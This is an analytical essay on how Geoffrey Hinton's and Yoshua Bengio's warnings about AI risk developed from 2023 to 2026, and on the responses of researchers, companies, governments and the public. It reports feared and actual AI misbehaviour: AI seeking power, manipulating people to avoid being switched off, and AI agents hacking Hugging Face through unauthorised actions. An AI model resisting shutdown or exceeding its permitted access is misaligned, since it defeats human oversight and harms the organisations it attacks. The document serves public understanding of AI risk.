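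At the side event he talked mostly about how AI goes wrong. He said that if capabilities keep improving and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get past people's defences. An AI might do harm by pursuing goals nobody chose or by persuading someone to act for it. His only claim about governance was that cybersecurity and human monitoring are necessary but not enough. He also said that alignment is solvable, which doesn't fit any of the columns.

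#### Hinton's interviews

Hinton changed more. In 2023 he was still explaining why he had changed his mind, which he did by describing what AI could do. The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the systems he was building, but that he now thought digital intelligence might be better. He also said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person (Fortune, 2023), that language models understood what they were saying, that they might reason better than people within five years, and that AI might one day rewrite its own code.

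Hinton's first concern was that AI might seek control and replace people. Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, described this risk as AI setting its own goals, such as gaining power, and MIT Sloan quotes him as calling it "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Fortune (2023), citing his CBS interview, reports that he also feared AI would manipulate people, even to stop them from switching it off. His remaining concerns were use by bad actors, fake news, unemployment and battlefield robots.

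In the same interviews he said much less about governance. He thought a pause was impossible. By October he wanted government regulation, a treaty against military robots, and experiments to understand AI, but he did not say what the regulation should contain.

In November 2026 he claimed that the agents had worked together to hack a company and that AI was close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. He warned of a major accident, extermination, and a society torn apart by unemployment and inequality. He called for AI systems to be approved before release, said lawsuits afterwards were no substitute, and backed mandatory tests with common government standards. He also wanted slower development and more work on living alongside superintelligence. Finland's president and 32 other countries supported the plan for tests and standards,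 which seems to be the initiative that Finland and Norway had launched with 22 signatories by September.

The rise from 27 to 50 per cent is weak evidence by itself. If ten of Hinton's 25 claims were assigned to 2026 at random, they would include at least five of the nine governance claims about 22 per cent of the time. What he said about governance is better evidence of a change. In 2023 he asked for regulation in general and rejected the best-known proposal for slowing AI. By November 2026 he had specified the institution he wanted, the evidence it should require, and the point at which a company would have to supply it.

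### Audiences, headlines and better AI

The audience explains some of the apparent changes. In the same month, Bengio spoke mostly about rules to the Security Council and mostly about how AI behaves at the side event. Those two talks differed more than his Senate statement and his Security Council speech three years later, both of which he prepared for people with the power to make rules. Hinton told the Atlantic that senators at the September briefing had responded well to the comparison with drug regulation. By November it was central to his argument, perhaps partly because it persuaded people.

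Journalists' choices also affect how Hinton's views appear to readers. In May 2023 *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported in its headline that Hinton regretted his life's work, but that month he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." He thought the work had been a wise decision at the time, though it might have turned out to be unfortunate. In November 2026 TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* put his doubts about developing AI in its headline, as did Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. These doubts are close to what he had told Lazarus, though they sound new. His belief that people were probably still in control received less attention. Landymore did report that Hinton denied being a "doomer", but combined his separate examples of a power shortage and a financial shutdown into a single disaster.

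Most of the evidence about Hinton comes from interviews in which journalists chose the questions and the quotations, while Bengio published many of his positions himself. The evidence that Bengio's demands stayed much the same is therefore stronger than the evidence that Hinton's attention moved by any particular amount.

Changes in AI also made some of Hinton's old arguments unnecessary. In 2023 he had to persuade people that machines might one day write their own code or get around their makers' restrictions. By 2026 he could point to agents that had done so, and spend more of an interview on how governments should respond.

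The July attack cannot explain most of his stricter demands, however, because many came before it. In July 2025, a year before the attack, he signed the Shanghai statement, which asked governments to make developers show that a system is safe before deploying it. That October, he signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. The attack gave him a vivid example to cite and a more attentive audience for positions he already held.

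## Did colleagues, companies and governments follow them?

Some colleagues moved towards Hinton and Bengio's view, though few have described a change of mind as openly as the two men did. In autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, but the immediate causes seem to have been that summer's incidents and pressure from their own staff. Bengio's influence on governments is easier to trace, because several gave him work or money.

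### Other converts

Signing a statement is poor evidence that someone has changed their mind. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he wrote that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". He did think catastrophic risk from AI and robotics was worth worrying about, because such machines act directly on the physical world, but he expected people to see new dangers long before they arrived.

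Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University best known for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is a much clearer case. He had been a prominent critic of the idea that language models understand anything. In a June 2023 podcast interview, he said he used to think machines were hundreds of years from rivalling human intelligence, but now thought they might do so in five years, or twenty, and could leave humanity behind or even end it. He called the experience "traumatic" because it overturned some of his most basic beliefs.

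A music program called EMI had frightened Hofstadter decades earlier, when a lecture audience mistook its imitation of Chopin for the real thing. He feared then that machines would devalue human creativity. In 2023 he also began to fear that AI endangered humanity itself and that the danger might be close, so it seems fair to count him as a convert.

He did much less about it than Hinton or Bengio. That summer he criticised people who treat GPT-4 as a reliable authority even though it has no experience of the world outside text. He warned that if enough people made that mistake, it would "undermine the very nature of truth" on which society depends (The Decoder, 2023). This could happen even if AI never became more intelligent than people. He does not seem to have campaigned for a law or joined a safety organisation.

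David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist whom Hinton often recommends, did change his work. He advised the AI company Cohere and the investment firm Radical Ventures until June 2023. That month he joined Anthropic, where he led a team of five that built tests to meet commitments in the company's safety policy, according to his CV. He left in October 2024. He now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once AI surpasses people, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Bengio's laboratory, LawZero, lists him among the people connected with it.

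Duvenaud's fear differs from theirs because he thinks people could lose control of the future even if every AI obeys its operator. Employers would replace workers with AI, and people who contribute little to the economy would find it harder to compete with machines for resources. This could happen even if LawZero built exactly the AI that Bengio wants. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that there was a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, by which he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. (Shapira's headline, *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, gives a higher figure.)

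The timing of Duvenaud's career moves fits a conversion in 2023, but he is not known to have described one. He may have been worried for years and waited for a suitable job. His case supports the claim that respected researchers were moving into safety work that year more than the claim that Hinton or Bengio persuaded them to.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Hinton and Bengio's argument about subgoals such as staying switched on. So most of the experts who agreed with their conclusion had never heard of one of the main arguments for it, at least by name. They may have been deferring to famous colleagues or thinking of other catastrophes. The experts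 also fell into two broad camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they might not be able to control. Without a comparable survey from before 2023, the results can't show whether the balance between the camps has shifted.

### LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, belongs firmly to the first camp. In June 2023 he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. Bengio's side therefore lost on the change in votes, but kept a majority.

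LeCun still held his view a year later, in August 2024, when Fortune (2024) grouped him with Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li as leaders in the field who considered the threat overhyped. They said artificial general intelligence was still decades away and that AI could help with what they saw as the true existential risks, such as climate change and pandemics. But LeCun has never argued that safety can be ignored, and his own design includes guardrails. He and Hinton disagree mostly about how close dangerous AI is and whether engineers will be able to control it.

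He has since left Meta to start a company that builds AI around models of the physical world. This fits his long-held opinion that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. His view of the attack on Hugging Face is less clear.

The events of 2026 make it harder to argue that powerful AI is decades away. Two years after the Fortune article, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. LeCun could answer that proving theorems is very different from acting competently in the physical world, which he has always said AI cannot do. That would be a reasonable defence of his research programme, but a weaker one of his confidence about safety, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage without acting in the physical world.

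### Bengio's letter to company staff

In his October 2026 essay for Transformer, a letter "to the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", Bengio addressed people who already believed him but still worked for the companies. By that autumn he was no longer mainly trying to persuade sceptics like LeCun.

He began with his own motivated reasoning. He had told himself someone else would find a solution in time, until ChatGPT made that too hard to believe. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened to colleagues' warnings much earlier.

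Bengio suspects that many company staff are reasoning the same way. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and described an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. Bengio's observation is shrewd, but it shows only that company researchers have a motive to believe they are doing good, and they might still be right.

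Bengio summarised the company heads' argument for racing before rejecting it. In his account, they think the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each American company believes it must get there before the others because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio replied that none of them is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, it hardly matters who wins. But his reply does not address the view that a careful company has, say, a one in three chance of keeping control and a careless one has none.

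He was harsher about the company heads than he had been at the UN. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given speeches there "very similar to mine", he wrote, but did not act like people who truly believed they had a choice. He cited the failed American plan of 1946 to control atomic weapons as a warning, and blamed its failure on a race that neither side would leave first. The comparison supports his plea for someone to stop first, but it also helps explain why so few do.

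Bengio said he was not judging those who stay, and conceded that they have "real reasons to continue", chiefly their inside access. He first asked them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of the effort. He then told those who truly put safety first to leave and invited them to join organisations like LawZero.

Several researchers had already left their companies before Bengio's letter encouraged the trend. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton blamed competition for every company spending too little on safety, and thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in the Atlantic that AI laboratories should be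 run like nuclear plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported this five days before Bengio's letter appeared.

### The case for staying

On 31 October, the widely read blogger Scott Alexander published the fullest argument against such appeals. He criticised "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), his name for a broader strategy than Bengio's. Its supporters hold that worried employees should quit and worried companies should stop, whatever their rivals do.

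In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes two plans. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he considers the best outcome. Plan C applies if governments fail to agree on one. The leading companies that care about alignment would pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed, perhaps two months or six. During the pause, they would use nearly superintelligent AI systems to help with alignment research, then release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned just before a less careful rival caught up. Alexander admits that this is dangerous. It also requires careful companies to be ahead and to have good safety teams, and both become less likely if everyone who cares about safety resigns.

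A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause, and humanity's chance of survival is 90 per cent with a pause and 40 per cent without one. The overall chance of survival is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

If an exodus of safety staff cut the chance of survival without a pause from 40 to 35 per cent, the resignations would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10 to about 18 per cent to keep the overall chance of survival the same. For someone who thinks the exodus would cut the chance of survival without a pause from only 5 to 4 per cent, the chance of a pause need only rise from 10 to about 11 per cent. People who expect Plan C to fail therefore have little to lose by quitting.

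Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied two days later in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He granted that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, which he called Alexander's strongest point. But he denied that a few more resignations would clearly damage Plan C, and thought it obvious that people who quit while raising the alarm achieve something. He also thought anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

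Coxon's resignation supports Mowshowitz's point about publicity, since it drew more attention than years of careful reports had. But later resignations will probably get less coverage than the first. Alexander's argument against quitting is strongest for researchers with nowhere useful to go, since those who leave for METR or LawZero are still working on safety.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving described a company that stops its own frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no other company pauses. It would lose some of its lead but keep its safety team. Irving argued that promising in advance to pause if others do, which Alexander might prefer, is not necessarily easier, because a company would have to act on ambiguous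 evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum who has admired Alexander since his teens, gave a more personal reply. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argued that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the cruder claim that America must win the race, because in both cases people who call AI dangerous decide that they are the good guys and should therefore build it faster. He said he had only medium confidence in this. The two plans differ in what the winner is supposed to do with its lead, but outsiders would have no way to make the winner use it as promised.

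In 2023 Hinton objected to a pause because others would carry on, which is close to Alexander's reasoning. But he left Google, and he has since joined the calls to slow down. He now wants a regulator like those for drugs, which would make the question less pressing because a careful company could wait for approval without falling behind a careless one. Bengio also wants such rules, but he wrote to the staff because he did not expect the rules to come in time.

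### Why the companies asked for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which was much the same reason Hinton gave for refusing to sign the pause letter in 2023.

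The companies' leaders went further in September. The table sets their statements beside the other events of those months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; company employees publish their statement |
| Late August | Benton leaves Anthropic |
| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic, a day after Pachocki's warning that the world is unprepared for a rapid rise in AI |
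| Following days | Amodei and other company heads call for a slower pace |
| 16 September | AFP publishes Bengio's remark that "we're losing control" |
| 23 September | Bengio, Altman and Amodei address the UN Security Council |
| 8 October | Bengio's letter to company staff |
| 13 October | Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists publish an open letter |

Pachocki also said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In his essay, Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI, with more outside observers, and warned that AI might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Hinton and Bengio made their most prominent statements of the season later, so those statements can't have caused Pachocki's or Amodei's.

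People who disagree about the danger of AI agree that staff resignations helped cause the latest public alarm. Carl Franzen, a journalist who worries more about people using AI to hurt each other, complained in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that Coxon's resignation had largely sparked "the latest round of AI doomsaying". In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026), Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also traced the surge in public attention to Coxon, and thought the company heads had added to it. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) cited both the resignation and the hacking by AI models as causes. AFP attributed the growing fear to departing staff, even in an article about Bengio.

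The incidents also influenced Hinton and Bengio. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the scientists' letter of 13 October followed several cybersecurity incidents in the news and asked for companies to make AI breaches public.

Altman and Amodei already thought AI might be dangerous before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm in 2023. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016. In 2026 they went further and said they wanted to slow down.

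Fortune (2026) reported that, partly in response to staff concern, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but that both were also working on new and more powerful models. A leading company may also welcome a slowdown that binds its rivals, since it would keep its lead.

Hinton and Bengio may still have had an indirect influence. By speaking out in 2023, they plausibly made it easier for younger researchers to say the same things without seeming eccentric, and some of the people who signed or resigned in 2026 had learned the field from their work. But their influence is hard to separate from that of everything else those researchers had read and seen. Influence also ran the other way, as when Roger Grosse persuaded Hinton to go public, so similarities between what Hinton and company staff say don't show who convinced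 whom.

### Public money

Governments began funding AI safety research at about the time of the two men's warnings, and Britain did so slightly before Hinton's. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models on 24 April 2023, a week before the news that Hinton had left Google. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, but so had many others, and ministers also wanted Britain to have a share of the industry. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

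Canada is better evidence of Bengio's influence. In April 2024 the government announced C$50 million for a national AI safety institute, and in 2026 it joined Germany in backing LawZero, which it probably would not have done without him. But the 2024 money was part of a C$2.4 billion package, most of it for computing power to help Canada's AI industry grow. Safety received about 2 per cent, far less than the roughly equal share both men had asked for in 2023.

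Hinton and Bengio have had mixed success on regulation, including with the bills they supported. Bengio influenced the rules most where officials gave him a formal role, as the European Commission did with its code of practice. The two men achieved less when they had only their fame to rely on. They could not save SB 1047, and they have not changed the Trump administration's policy.

### Public opinion

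Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. By August 2023, 52 per cent were. Hinton and Bengio first gave their warnings between those dates, but ChatGPT also spread and GPT-4 was released in that period, and Pew's question was not about extinction. The figure was 50 per cent in June 2025. By then Hinton had won the Nobel Prize and Bengio had published the first full International AI Safety Report, without any visible effect on the figure.

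Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI persuade people, in three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They showed randomly chosen groups different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. So publicity like Hinton's probably does raise concern, and critics who say it distracts the public from more immediate problems seem to be mistaken.

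*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change from a weaker test. In March 2026, researchers surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of two or three people.

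The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. The researchers also did not show that the change lasted. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered it. If famous scientists' warnings work in the same way, Hinton and Bengio have had a better chance of persuading voters and politicians than experts such as LeCun.

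Neither study used a warning from Hinton or Bengio in particular, so the effect of their reputations remains untested. A researcher could measure it fairly cheaply by showing two random groups the same warning, attributed to Hinton for one group and to an unknown scientist for the other.
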